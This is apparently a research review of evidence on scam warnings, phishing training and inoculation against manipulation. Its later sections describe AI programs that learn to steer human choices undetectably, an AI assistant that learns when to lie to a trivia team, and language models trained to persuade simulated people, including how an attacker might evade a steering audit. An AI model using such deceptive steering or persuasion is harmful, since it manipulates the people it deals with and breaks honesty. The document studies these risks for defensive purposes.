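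With warnings like those banks already used, 22 percent of users paid the fraudster. Adding text about how much money they could lose reduced this to 18 percent. Adding prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank reduced it to 10 percent. The best version combined these buttons with warnings that appeared mainly on risky payments, and 4 percent of its users paid.

The extra text also no longer had a significant effect when the fraudulent request came third, after two honest ones, although the buttons still worked. People may have learned within a few minutes to skip the text. It made no difference to how people responded to the fake tax demand, perhaps because they were more afraid of the tax office than of losing the money.

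Participants completed fewer honest payments with the best version of the app (50 percent) than with the standard one (57 percent). Showing warnings only on risky payments, without the extra buttons, raised the figure to about 65 percent but did little to prevent fraud. The researchers think they may have overstated the drop in honest payments, because they had told everyone at the start that some requests might not be legitimate.

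That instruction probably made the warnings look more effective too. A more serious limitation is that nobody was on the phone telling participants which button to press. Ruth's caller talked her through every screen, and he would presumably have talked her past a "cancel" button. The FTC committee describes an experiment closer to her situation. A friendly researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal information. Some copies carried a warning on every page never to share personal data or bank details. People who saw the warning were not significantly less likely to give their bank account number.

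The committee found strong evidence that people comply with warnings less as they get used to them, and that this can carry over to a new warning that resembles old ones. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), which consultants wrote for the UK regulator, calls this habit of clicking through warnings "muscle memory". The consultants suggest that banks show fewer warnings and save them for risky payments. They also suggest warning people earlier, for instance on the marketplace where they find an item, because someone who has reached the payment screen may already have decided to pay. Their case rests mostly on research in other areas, and they didn't evaluate the warnings that banks currently use.

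The committee also found that a warning works better if it interrupts the task and requires a decision than if people can close it. On a real payment platform, users were less likely to ignore messages that seemed to be about their own transaction, such as "You may be scammed", than generic ones. Larger type helps, as does varying the design so that the warning doesn't become familiar. But people are less likely to comply with a warning when they are stressed or distracted, and scammers are good at causing both stress and distraction.

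Warnings given in advance help only if their effect lasts until the scam arrives. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reported a randomized experiment with a representative sample of US adults, in which short online lessons made people less susceptible to fraud. The benefit lasted at least three months if people received a reminder, but according to the FTC committee it was gone after six months. A smaller study found no benefit from a leaflet about technical support scams two weeks after participants received it. The researchers had also given participants an ID holder with another warning in it, but more than half still complied with a staged scam that required them to read a number off the back of the ID.

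### Scams that warnings do stop

Warnings can work even on people who have been defrauded before. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes a trial by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), in which volunteers telephoned 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some about fraud and asked others about television. When a mock fraudster called two or four weeks later, those who had been warned were less likely to cooperate.

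Bank staff sometimes notice signs of a scam that an on-screen warning can't detect. In April 2025 two customers returned to a British branch to withdraw £15,000 for roofers who had already taken £16,000 from them. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested both roofers. UK Finance cites this case as an example of the Banking Protocol, which trains branch staff to recognize victims and alert the police. The protocol led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, saved customers £58.8 million.

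Training appears to help in the United States too. In 2018 AARP tested a program with 1,816 employees of 82 financial institutions, and researchers at Virginia Tech compared those who took it with a control group. Over the next six months, the trained group saved customers 12 times more money from financial exploitation, though that term often covers theft by relatives as well as scams by strangers.

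UK cases of the scam that caught Ruth and Aliyah, in which criminals pose as the police or the victim's bank, fell 80 percent, from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused the drop.

Another possible cause is a rule that made banks refund most victims, which gave banks a stronger reason to block suspicious payments. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation credited the policy with reducing losses in its first year. But the rule took effect in October 2024, and cases had already fallen to 7,789 that year, so it can't explain most of the decline. Other measures might explain it, such as checking that the name on an account matches the name the customer typed. The timing fits UK Finance's explanation but doesn't show how much the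 warnings contributed.

Total losses from scams in which victims make the transfer themselves hardly changed over the same period, from £583 million in 2021 to £576 million in 2025, because losses to fake investments and fake sellers rose to record levels. Some criminals may have switched from impersonating banks to these scams, but the totals can't show whether the same people committed both.

Most of this fraud still relies on familiar stories. Banks told Open Banking (2026), the UK body for payments made through outside apps, that fraud was becoming more sophisticated rather than changing fundamentally. Their feedback was anecdotal, but it fits UK Finance's case counts. In 2025, 71 percent of the cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods or services that never arrive, and the average loss was £671.

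## Does learning known tactics protect people against unfamiliar ones?

Training on familiar tactics might help people with unfamiliar ones by teaching them how manipulation works in general, or just by making them more suspicious. Workplace phishing training is a good place to look for either effect, because employers give it to thousands of people and can record who clicks on what afterwards.

### A hospital's phishing trial

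In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed an eight-month experiment on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Roughly once a month, the security staff sent each employee a fake phishing email. The emails used ten lures, or stories meant to get the reader to click, ranging from a password problem to a change in vacation policy. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

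The hospital randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In four of them, employees who clicked saw training immediately: a page of general tips, a general question-and-answer exercise, or a version of either rewritten around the email that had just fooled them. The fifth group, the controls, saw only an error page. Without this group, the results would have been very hard to interpret, because a company that happens to send emails that are easier to spot at the end of the year than at the start will see its failure rate fall even if nobody has learned anything.

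On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the controls. The choice of lure made far more difference, as these six examples show.

| Lure | Untrained employees who clicked | Trained employees who clicked (range across four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Compromised login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Open enrollment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
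| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

An attacker who switched from the password email to the vacation email would gain about 29 percentage points, or 17 times the reduction from training. The attacker could also find the better lure easily, since a gap this large would usually show up after about thirty emails of each kind. Open enrollment and vacation policy are both about staff benefits, so topic alone is a poor guide to which lure will work, and an attacker would do better to test lures than to guess.

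Many employees who avoided one lure clicked on a later one. About 10 percent clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. Some of them would presumably have stopped before giving away a password, but one person who went further might be enough to let an attacker into a hospital's network.

Because the lure nearly always changed from month to month, the trial also tested whether a lesson about one email helped with a different one. Training seems to have helped a lot with the compromised-account email, one of the most familiar kinds of phishing, and hardly at all with the vacation-policy email. But familiarity doesn't fully explain the results, because training made no difference with the equally standard password email and helped a little with the less standard dress-code email.

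The trial tested training as employers deliver it, so it doesn't show how much an attentive student could learn. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24 percent of the users who received training formally completed it. Most employees saw no training in a given month because they hadn't clicked on a lure. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click on a later lure, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with. People who completed more static lessons were more likely to click.

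Other workplace studies also found little or no benefit from phishing training. One study of 12,511 people found no significant effect. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment by Lain and others with 14,000 employees, in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a smaller follow-up by the same team, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning employees that failing again would have consequences. This suggests that training helped by reminding employees that phishing exists, and that its educational content added little.

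### Inoculation, from arguments to tactics

The more optimistic evidence comes from inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened, refuted example of manipulation so that they resist later attempts. The social psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. His experiments used cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people had rarely heard them challenged, such as the belief that it is good to brush your teeth after every meal. McGuire suspected these beliefs would be easy to attack because their holders had never needed to defend them.

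Some participants read arguments supporting the truism, while others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. Everyone then read a stronger attack on the truism. Those who had read the refuted arguments held on to their belief better than those who had read only supporting arguments. A typical inoculation therefore combines a warning that somebody may try to change your mind with an example of how to answer them.

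McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis also tested whether this protection extended to arguments that the lesson hadn't covered. In a "refutational same" design, the later attack uses arguments already refuted in the lesson. In a "refutational different" design, it uses other arguments against the same belief. For example, someone might read why brushing doesn't wear away enamel and then face the claim that it damages the gums. The lesson helped in both cases. The result in the "different" design is the original form of cross-protection, which is resistance to arguments or tactics that the training did not cover.

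Later experiments mostly agreed. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010) and found the two designs equally effective. The average effect of inoculation was 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which means that a typical inoculated person resisted better than about two thirds of people who had no inoculation.

These studies are the main early evidence that resistance can extend to attacks the lesson didn't cover, and they are quite good evidence for the situation they tested. After seeing one attack on a belief, people may realize that it needs defending and start to think of their own answers. But the participants knew which belief was at stake, because they had read about toothbrushing and the attack was on the same topic. A bank customer can't prepare this way, because the next scam might concern a parcel, a grandchild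 or an investment.

More recent researchers have therefore tried to inoculate people against tactics. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news site, tries to win followers without losing credibility, and learns six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarizing groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, treat this as a form of refutational-different inoculation because the posts people see later will be about other subjects. But the technique stays the same while the belief changes, so this is a different sort of test from McGuire's, which varied the arguments against a single belief.

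### Telling good from bad, or distrusting everything

Someone who trusted nobody would be well protected against unfamiliar tactics, but she would also distrust her bank, her doctor and her daughter. Anyone who claims that learning known tactics protects people against unfamiliar ones therefore has to rule out that the protection comes from greater distrust of everyone.

Suppose a reader sees ten honest posts and ten manipulative ones, and is asked to flag the manipulative ones. She flags five of them, along with two honest posts. After a lesson, she flags seven manipulative posts. If she still flags only two honest ones, she has become better at telling them apart. If she now flags four honest ones, she has mostly lowered her threshold for calling something manipulative. A study using only manipulative posts would measure the same improvement in both cases.

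Signal detection theory separately measures discrimination, which is how well someone tells manipulative posts from others, and response bias, which is how ready they are to call any post suspect. In an earlier reanalysis of inoculation games, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players became more skeptical but no better at telling the posts apart, which was a serious problem for the whole approach.

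Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, have since applied the theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. Both games and videos helped participants distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and participants did not become more skeptical or more credulous overall. General distrust is therefore an unlikely explanation for the average benefit. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped create *Bad News*, but the result rests on far more data than most individual experiments have.

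The average hides some failures. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested six short videos in two experiments with about 1,600 people each. Every video made people more likely to notice the tactic or fallacy it described, but only the videos on polarization and straw-man arguments clearly improved people's ability to tell posts that used it from posts that didn't. The video about moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust both kinds of post.

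Scam training can also make people warier of genuine offers, but this effect may not last. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) describes a mobile game that teaches six tactics common in Indian scams, including false authority, urgency and small requests that grow into larger ones. In a trial with 3,000 people, those who played for 15 minutes became better at identifying scams than those who watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game. Players also became warier of genuine cashback offers and discounts. Three weeks later, this wariness had gone but the improvement at identifying scams remained.

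### A new example is not a new tactic

Claims that a lesson "generalizes" often conflate two different results. Someone who learned about impersonation from a lesson about a fake bank employee might recognize a fake courier, which is a new example of the same tactic. They might also resist a scammer who impersonates nobody and instead spends a month becoming their friend, a tactic the lesson never mentioned. Only this second ability would help against an attacker who has read the lesson and switched tactics.

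Nearly all the evidence concerns new examples of taught tactics. According to Roozenbeek and colleagues, researchers had mostly evaluated *Bad News* with invented posts, each designed to use one of the game's six techniques. The makers of *ShieldUp!* argue that their approach offers cross-protection, but they define this as recognizing a taught technique in a new scenario. They also built the game and the test from the same collection of 31 victims' stories, so the test was unlikely to include a tactic the game had left out.

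A recent experiment comes closer to testing unfamiliar tactics but doesn't quite do so. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted them into 13 groups. They taught these strategies to some of 749 American adults, along with a reminder that a persuasive message isn't necessarily false. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate the believability of 20 claims about recent events, and an AI had written all the false ones.

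The full briefing widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points on topics that participants called unfamiliar, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in true claims barely changed. The larger effect on unfamiliar topics is encouraging, because new manipulation will often concern things the target knows little about. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. In addition, 85 percent of people in the groups that had to learn the strategies finished the study, compared with 92 percent in the other groups.

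The new claims probably used familiar tactics. The 13 groups cover more than 99.9 percent of the claims in the collection, and some are very broad. "Authority" and "emotional appeal" each appear in about 65 percent of the claims. It's hard to imagine a false claim that would count as using an untaught strategy. True claims use the same broad strategies, which is presumably why the reminder was needed.

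Guo and colleagues also gave their playbook to an attacker, a language model that wrote 2,000 false claims, some of them with the playbook's help. A second model rated how believable the claims were while playing the part of 100 different people. The playbook raised the average rating from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. Briefing the simulated readers with the same playbook lowered their ratings by 0.60 points on average, more than canceling the attacker's gain. Few tests give the attacker the defender's own playbook, but this attacker used it as a source of ideas and didn't try to avoid the tactics in it. It also had no chance to learn from the readers' reactions.

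### Tests with untaught tactics

Few experiments test whether learning one set of tactics protects people against others, and the closest ones are hard to interpret. Biddlestone's team pointed out that earlier studies of inoculation videos had not been able to examine this. The team planned to explore the question with the six new videos, but the main results concern the tactic each video taught.

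The most direct measurements come from two experiments that Roozenbeek and colleagues ran inside the game *Bad News*. In the first, 1,216 players rated real social media posts before and after playing. Nearly all the misleading posts used one of the six techniques the game teaches, and players found them less reliable afterwards (d = 0.37). In the second, 968 players rated the accuracy of false headlines that did not explicitly use any of the six, and the effect was smaller (d = 0.10). An effect of that size means that 54 percent of the ratings after the game were below the average from before it, compared with about 50 percent if the game had no effect.

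The evidence for even this small effect is weak. Each player saw one of two sets of headlines before the game and the other afterwards. People who rated set A after playing gave its false headlines an average of 2.41 out of 7, compared with 2.66 from people who hadn't played yet. For set B the averages were 2.40 after playing and 2.36 before, so the game made no difference. The whole benefit came from four headlines. Neither experiment had a group that didn't play, and the participants had chosen to visit a website about fake news.

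Comparing the two effects is also risky because players rated reliability in one experiment and accuracy in the other. The first experiment showed players the same posts twice, which may have made it easier to notice what had changed, while the second used new headlines.

The second experiment has a deeper problem as a test of untaught tactics, because the researchers did not choose its false headlines for using a different tactic. A plain false statement may be easier to doubt than a skilled manipulation, or harder, since it offers no technique to notice. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their result partial cross-protection and leave open whether learning about conspiracy theories, for instance, would help people recognize impersonation.

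A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. Researchers could teach three tactics to one group and three different tactics to a second, give a third group no lesson, and test everyone on all six tactics, with honest messages mixed in. Each tactic would then be unfamiliar to one of the trained groups. Comparing that group with the untrained group would show whether the lesson had made unfamiliar tactics easier to resist.

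*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this. Participants saw a 90-second video about emotionally manipulative language partway through a simulated social media feed. In one experiment with 951 participants, the feed also contained posts with four tactics that the video didn't mention: personal attacks, false dilemmas, scapegoating and incoherent arguments. There was weak evidence that the video changed how people engaged with these posts. But it had no significant effect on the sharing of the emotional posts it was about, which makes it hard to credit the video with much of the change in engagement with the others.

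Another way to prepare people for unfamiliar tactics is to strengthen their general outlook without teaching any tactics. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tested six short texts of this kind on 6,816 people. One explained the scientific consensus on climate change, another the trustworthiness of climate scientists, and a third asked readers to think about accuracy. Participants then read 20 real pieces of climate disinformation from Twitter. The disinformation lowered their belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and their feelings about climate action by 0.33. The researchers found almost no evidence that any of the texts protected them. One short text may be too little against 20 pieces of disinformation, but a persistent attacker will also send repeated messages.

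The 2020 review *Citizens Versus the Internet* states that inoculation is ineffective against unexpected or novel deceptive techniques. That claim is too strong, since the later *Bad News* experiment found a small effect, at least in one set of headlines. But nobody has shown that learning one tactic gives people useful protection against a truly different one, and until somebody does, it is safest to assume that such protection is weak. There is much better evidence that people can recognize a taught tactic in a new setting, at least when asked to look for it.

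### Recognizing a tactic without being asked

Most inoculation studies show people a post and ask how manipulative or reliable it is, which alerts them to what they should look for. Victims of manipulation rarely get such a hint, so Wang and colleagues let people scroll freely through a feed and recorded what they liked and shared.

The video on emotional language reduced sharing in only one of four experiments, which had 3,832 participants in total. In that experiment, the only manipulative posts in the feed were invented ones that used emotional language, and the effect was small (d = 0.16). The effect disappeared when the researchers added invented posts with other tactics. The taught tactic was unchanged in this mixed feed, but people also had other posts to look at. The effect did not appear in the two experiments with real tweets either.

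The results with real tweets are weaker evidence against the video than they seem. A computer program selected the tweets for positive or negative sentiment, and a heartfelt tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, so someone who understood the video might still share one. The mixed feed result is harder to discount, because experts wrote the posts as clear examples of manipulation. However, people can share a post without believing it, and the researchers didn't ask what people believed.

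The playbook experiment also suggests that people seldom apply their lessons unprompted. Participants explained each of their ratings in their own words. Minutes after the full briefing, which included practice exercises, participants named a taught strategy in only 4.1 percent of their explanations for false claims. Those who received no briefing did so in 1.3 percent of theirs. Some people may have used what they learned without mentioning it.

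If people overlook a tactic they have just studied because their feed is busy, they will probably find it even harder to recognize an unfamiliar one, because they have to work out for themselves what is wrong with it. A prompt at the right moment might help more than a better lesson. Guo and colleagues cite a trial in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved people's judgment of accuracy only when combined with a reminder to consider whether the content was true.

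### Fading and boosters

People start to forget what they learn. Ho and colleagues review earlier research on security courses in which employees and students did better on quizzes right after the course, but their scores returned to where they had started after four or five months. In one study, the improvement was gone after a month.

UC San Diego Health also required an annual security course, which employees took at different times of year. This let the researchers compare people who had finished it in the past month with people who had last finished it more than a year earlier. The two groups clicked on phishing links at about the same rate, and there was no significant trend among employees in between. If the course had worked well and its effect had slowly worn off, recent students would have clicked less. Either the benefit faded within weeks or there was little to begin with.

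Inoculation seems to last somewhat longer, though estimates vary with what people learned and how researchers tested them. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a climate study in which inoculation still gave full protection after a week. The *ShieldUp!* players kept their advantage for 21 days, but the researchers didn't follow up with the untrained group, so practice with the test might explain some of it. The effects of *Bad News* were detectable for up to 13 weeks if players received regular reminders.

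Such reminders, known as boosters, can be a short repeat of the lesson, a message that recalls its main points, or just another test. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarizes five American studies of boosters. Boosters that refreshed people's memory helped, and without reinforcement the protection was modest and faded relatively quickly. Up to 60 percent of participants dropped out of one study by day 30, which left some comparisons inconclusive. A reminder also prolonged the benefit of the fraud lessons by Burke and colleagues.

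Experiments may overstate how long a lesson lasts in ordinary life, because a test can act as a booster. Wang's team notes that inoculation tends to work less well if people don't take a test immediately afterwards. Someone who sees an inoculation video before a YouTube clip usually isn't tested, either right away or a week later.

Training's protection may fade faster against unfamiliar tactics than against familiar ones. If training helps with untaught tactics mainly by making people more alert, that help should last only as long as the alertness. In the *ShieldUp!* trial, players' extra wariness toward genuine offers was gone within three weeks, but they could still spot the kinds of scam they had studied. Nobody has measured whether resistance to untaught tactics fades as quickly as that wariness did, and doing so would first require an experiment that reliably produces such resistance.

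Follow-up lessons, or boosters, also tend to repeat the original lesson. This helps people remember the tactics they were taught, which is useful while scammers still use them, but the longer the lesson stays the same, the more it benefits attackers who have switched to new tactics. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends preparing people for the most common and insidious methods and updating the lessons regularly, much as scientists update flu vaccines.

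## Can a machine find ways to influence people that nobody has listed?

If lessons mainly protect people against the tactics they teach, an attacker would gain a lot from a tactic nobody has listed. Machines can already find effective ways to steer people without starting from a list, though most of what they have found resembles something people already knew. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) give the clearest demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They built programs that influenced players in three simple games. The programs controlled only what happened in the game, such as when a choice was rewarded, and made no arguments or appeals.

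### Practicing on a simulated player

The researchers began with records of people playing each game without interference. They used these to train a small recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a memory of earlier events, to predict a player's next choice. Once it predicted well, it could stand in for a person.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer this simulated player, rewarding it when the player behaved as they wanted. They gave it no information about how people can be influenced. Finally, they used the trained program on real people.

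In principle, the second program could have learned from people directly, but it needed far too many games. For one of the three tasks, the researchers compared 18 versions of the program at nine stages of training, running 2,000 simulated games for each version at each stage, or 324,000 games just to pick the best version. The simulated player took little computation to run, since none of the networks that stood in for people had more than ten units.

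### Three games

The first game came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). A player chooses between two squares 100 times, and each choice produces either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before every choice, the program sets whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. Its goal is to make the player favor one square, the target, but it has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game.

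The 157 people who played against the program chose the target square 70 percent of the time on average, whereas a player with no reason to prefer either square would choose it half the time. The simulated player, trained on data from 484 other people, had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time.

Simulated games show how the program did this. In one, it first rewarded the target repeatedly until the player was choosing it steadily. It then rewarded only some of those choices, which was enough to keep the player there and saved rewards for later. It still had to put 25 rewards on the other square, so it did that when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If a player has a 90 percent chance of choosing left, a reward on the right will probably go unseen, but it still counts toward the 25. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the rewards.

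The program also adjusted to the player's habits. When one simulated player strayed to the other square, the program briefly put rewards on the target more often to bring them back. Another tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The program withheld the reward on each such try, then put one on the other square the next turn, when the player had just left.

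No single message in this game would look suspicious, so a list of red flags would have nothing to match. Every face was truthful, because the program fixed the rewards before the player chose and then gave what it had assigned. A player who concluded that the target was rewarded more often was right about the choices they had made. The program influenced players through the timing of the rewards, and only someone who could see the rewards the player missed would notice.

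The second game tested self-control. In 350 quick trials, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The program chose when the rare shapes appeared. The 139 people who faced its schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The program put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert. The effect was small, though the program controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no information about how each player was doing.

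In the third game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. One version of the program learned to maximize its own earnings. Against 209 people, it repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a person invested very little at first, it repaid up to 75 percent to coax them into investing more. The program earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

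The researchers trained another version to make the two sides' final earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. The earnings gap was smaller than with either the selfish program or random repayments. The method can therefore find ways to encourage cooperation as well as exploit it, depending on what the designer rewards.

### Failures that nobody sees

Most defenses based on known tactics depend on attackers making mistakes in public. A scammer who tries a clumsy script on 1,000 people gives each of them a chance to report it, and an attacker probing an email filter leaves a record of blocked messages. The steering program instead learned by trial and error against a neural network. For the two-square game, that network was trained on already published data from people who had played an ordinary version. Defenders therefore had no victims, complaints or failed attempts to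 study before people first faced the program in the real test, and by then its technique was finished.

This works only if the simulation is good enough. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. It led Q-learning to the target 73.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no influence, but it led the network that imitated people there only 58.1 percent of the time. The program that had practiced on imitated people did no better against Q-learning, at 55.2 percent. Most of each program's advantage therefore came from practicing on the same kind of player it later faced. An attacker with a poor simulation would fail to influence many real people, and some of them would notice the attempt.

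Truly new tactics are also harder to discover this way. The network learned from ordinary games, so its predictions are least reliable in situations that those games rarely produce, and unusual tactics tend to create such situations. A tactic may work on the simulated player because the simulation is wrong, and then have no effect on a person. The researchers suggest collecting new data when this happens, retraining the simulated player and trying again. An attacker who did this would still reveal some failed attempts to real people, though presumably far fewer than one who learned everything from them.

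### Looking for steering in people's choices

If the messages look innocent, a defender could examine how the recipients behave. In *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this, based on the two-square game and the self-control game. They fitted a network of just four units to people's choices and looked for its attractors, the preferences it settles into.

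When choices went unrewarded, players' preference normally settled slightly below neutral, at −0.24, but under steering it settled at +1.11. If these are ordinary log-odds, the chance of choosing the option rose from about 44 to 75 percent. Roughly speaking, unrewarded choices no longer put players off. George and colleagues conclude that the steering changed the whole pattern of people's responses instead of nudging them one choice at a time.

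The proposed audit would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, calculate where the user's preference settles when rewards stop, and flag anyone whose settled preference is far outside the normal range. An auditor wouldn't need to know which tactic had caused the change.

Outside the laboratory, the audit would need detailed records, which usually belong to the company that might be doing the steering, and a comparison group that nobody has steered. It would also flag some people who have good reasons for their behavior, such as a customer who stays with a product after a disappointment because it is better than the alternatives. An adaptive attacker could add the audit to its simulation and search for steering that stays within the normal range.

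The same analysis could help an attacker choose victims. People's patterns before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

### Learning when to lie

A program that gives advice has more ways to influence people than one that only hands out rewards. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested this with 75 university students in 25 teams of three. Each team answered 25 trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. After discussing a question, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

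For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75 percent of the time. In the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score. A lie could lose the team points now but would also reduce the assistant's influence later, so the assistant used a model of how trust changes to decide when to lie. When it lied, it backed the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player had the wrong answer, so that the false answer had the support of the person the team had most reason to believe.

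The researchers compared attacks based on two models of trust. One model was a neural network fitted to data from human teams, and attacks based on it clearly reduced the scores of the 13 teams that faced them. The other was adapted from an existing psychological theory. Attacks based on it also reduced the scores of 12 other teams, but by an amount that could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). With so few teams, the size of the difference between the two is uncertain, but the model fitted to people's behavior apparently captured something useful that the theory had missed.

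Players did learn to distrust the assistant, but Musaffar and colleagues think they learned too late, after most of the harm was done. The assistant only had to discover the timing for itself, because the researchers had designed both the honest opening and the way it lied.

### Language models that practice persuasion

A machine has far more freedom in conversation than in giving trivia answers. Other researchers have run large studies of how chatbots persuade people, but most recent work that trains language models to persuade by trial and error uses other language models as the targets.

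The most elaborate example is *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), in which Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to win agreement in conversations about subjects such as health care, financial advice and personal relationships. A larger model played the other person in the conversation, who had a hidden reason to resist, such as a threatened identity or a dislike of pressure.

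A final yes or no reveals little about which remark made the difference, so the researchers questioned the simulated person after every turn, in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded. They asked whether it felt understood, whether the persuader was persuasive and whether it was becoming more open to the idea. They used the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" to calculate how much each remark had swayed it, and rewarded the persuader accordingly. A scammer can't question a human target this way, so a simulated target can provide much better feedback, as well as more of it.

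The trained persuader won full agreement in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best untrained model tested. A persuader trained with rewards only for the result and overall quality of the conversation reached 35.8 percent. In a smaller test, the trained persuader also persuaded simulated people based on other models, with agreement rates of 75 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

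The persuader's strategy was fairly conventional. About 80 percent of its opening remarks contained a question about the other side's concerns. It then asked fewer questions, offered specific plans and requested a decision. Nobody had told it to proceed in these stages, but the researchers had built simulated people whose resistance depended on a hidden cause, so finding that cause was bound to help. They had also included rules from published psychology, such as one that made a simulated person permanently resistant to a strategy if the persuader used it more than twice without making progress. A persuader that practices in such a simulation will mostly learn to exploit the psychology its designers already know, along with any quirks of the model simulating the people.

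In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used targets with fewer built-in rules. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to change another model's opinion on controversial claims. In three-round conversations, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. It also helped against two models that the persuader had never practiced on, though only slightly for one of them. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, shifted the original target by 1.27 points, so general ability mattered more than practice.

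The only human participants in that study were 45 judges, who read transcripts and generally found the target model's changes of mind reasonable. This is some evidence that the simulation was plausible, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have changed the judges' own minds.

The most common strategies for both small and large models were evidence, credibility and impact (an emphasis on consequences). But a language model assigned these labels from an existing taxonomy of human persuasion, and Liu and colleagues likewise counted five kinds of conversational move that they had defined themselves. Neither analysis was likely to discover an unlisted tactic, because it would have been placed in the nearest existing category or in none.

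Some training only teaches models to choose among known tactics. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The models tried to persuade other models of false facts, such as that a writer had worked in Paris instead of Munich. When they weren't told which tactic to use, they repeated a few weak approaches. Assigning a tactic often helped, but no tactic was best for every kind of fact. After training on pairs of successful and failed attempts, the models became better at choosing a tactic to suit the case.

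### Better simulated people

All these results depend on how closely the simulated targets resemble people. Language models are an awkward substitute. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that they can overestimate how rational people are. A persuader that has practiced only on very reasonable targets may be unprepared for a stubborn one.

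Their solution is to make the simulated person follow an equation from research on human judgment. One of these, Grether's α-β model, can be written for a choice between guilt and innocence as:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

A perfectly rational person has α = 1 and β = 1. If β is 0.5, evidence that should quadruple the odds of guilt only doubles them, so the person learns too little from what they hear. If α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they believed before.

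Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, with one model as the prosecutor and another as the court. Small models that had practiced on several kinds of decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models that had practiced only on rational ones. The advantage remained when the target was GPT-5-mini with its default behavior. The gain is modest and the targets were all models, but the result suggests that an attacker could use published findings about human error to improve a simulation without collecting much new data.

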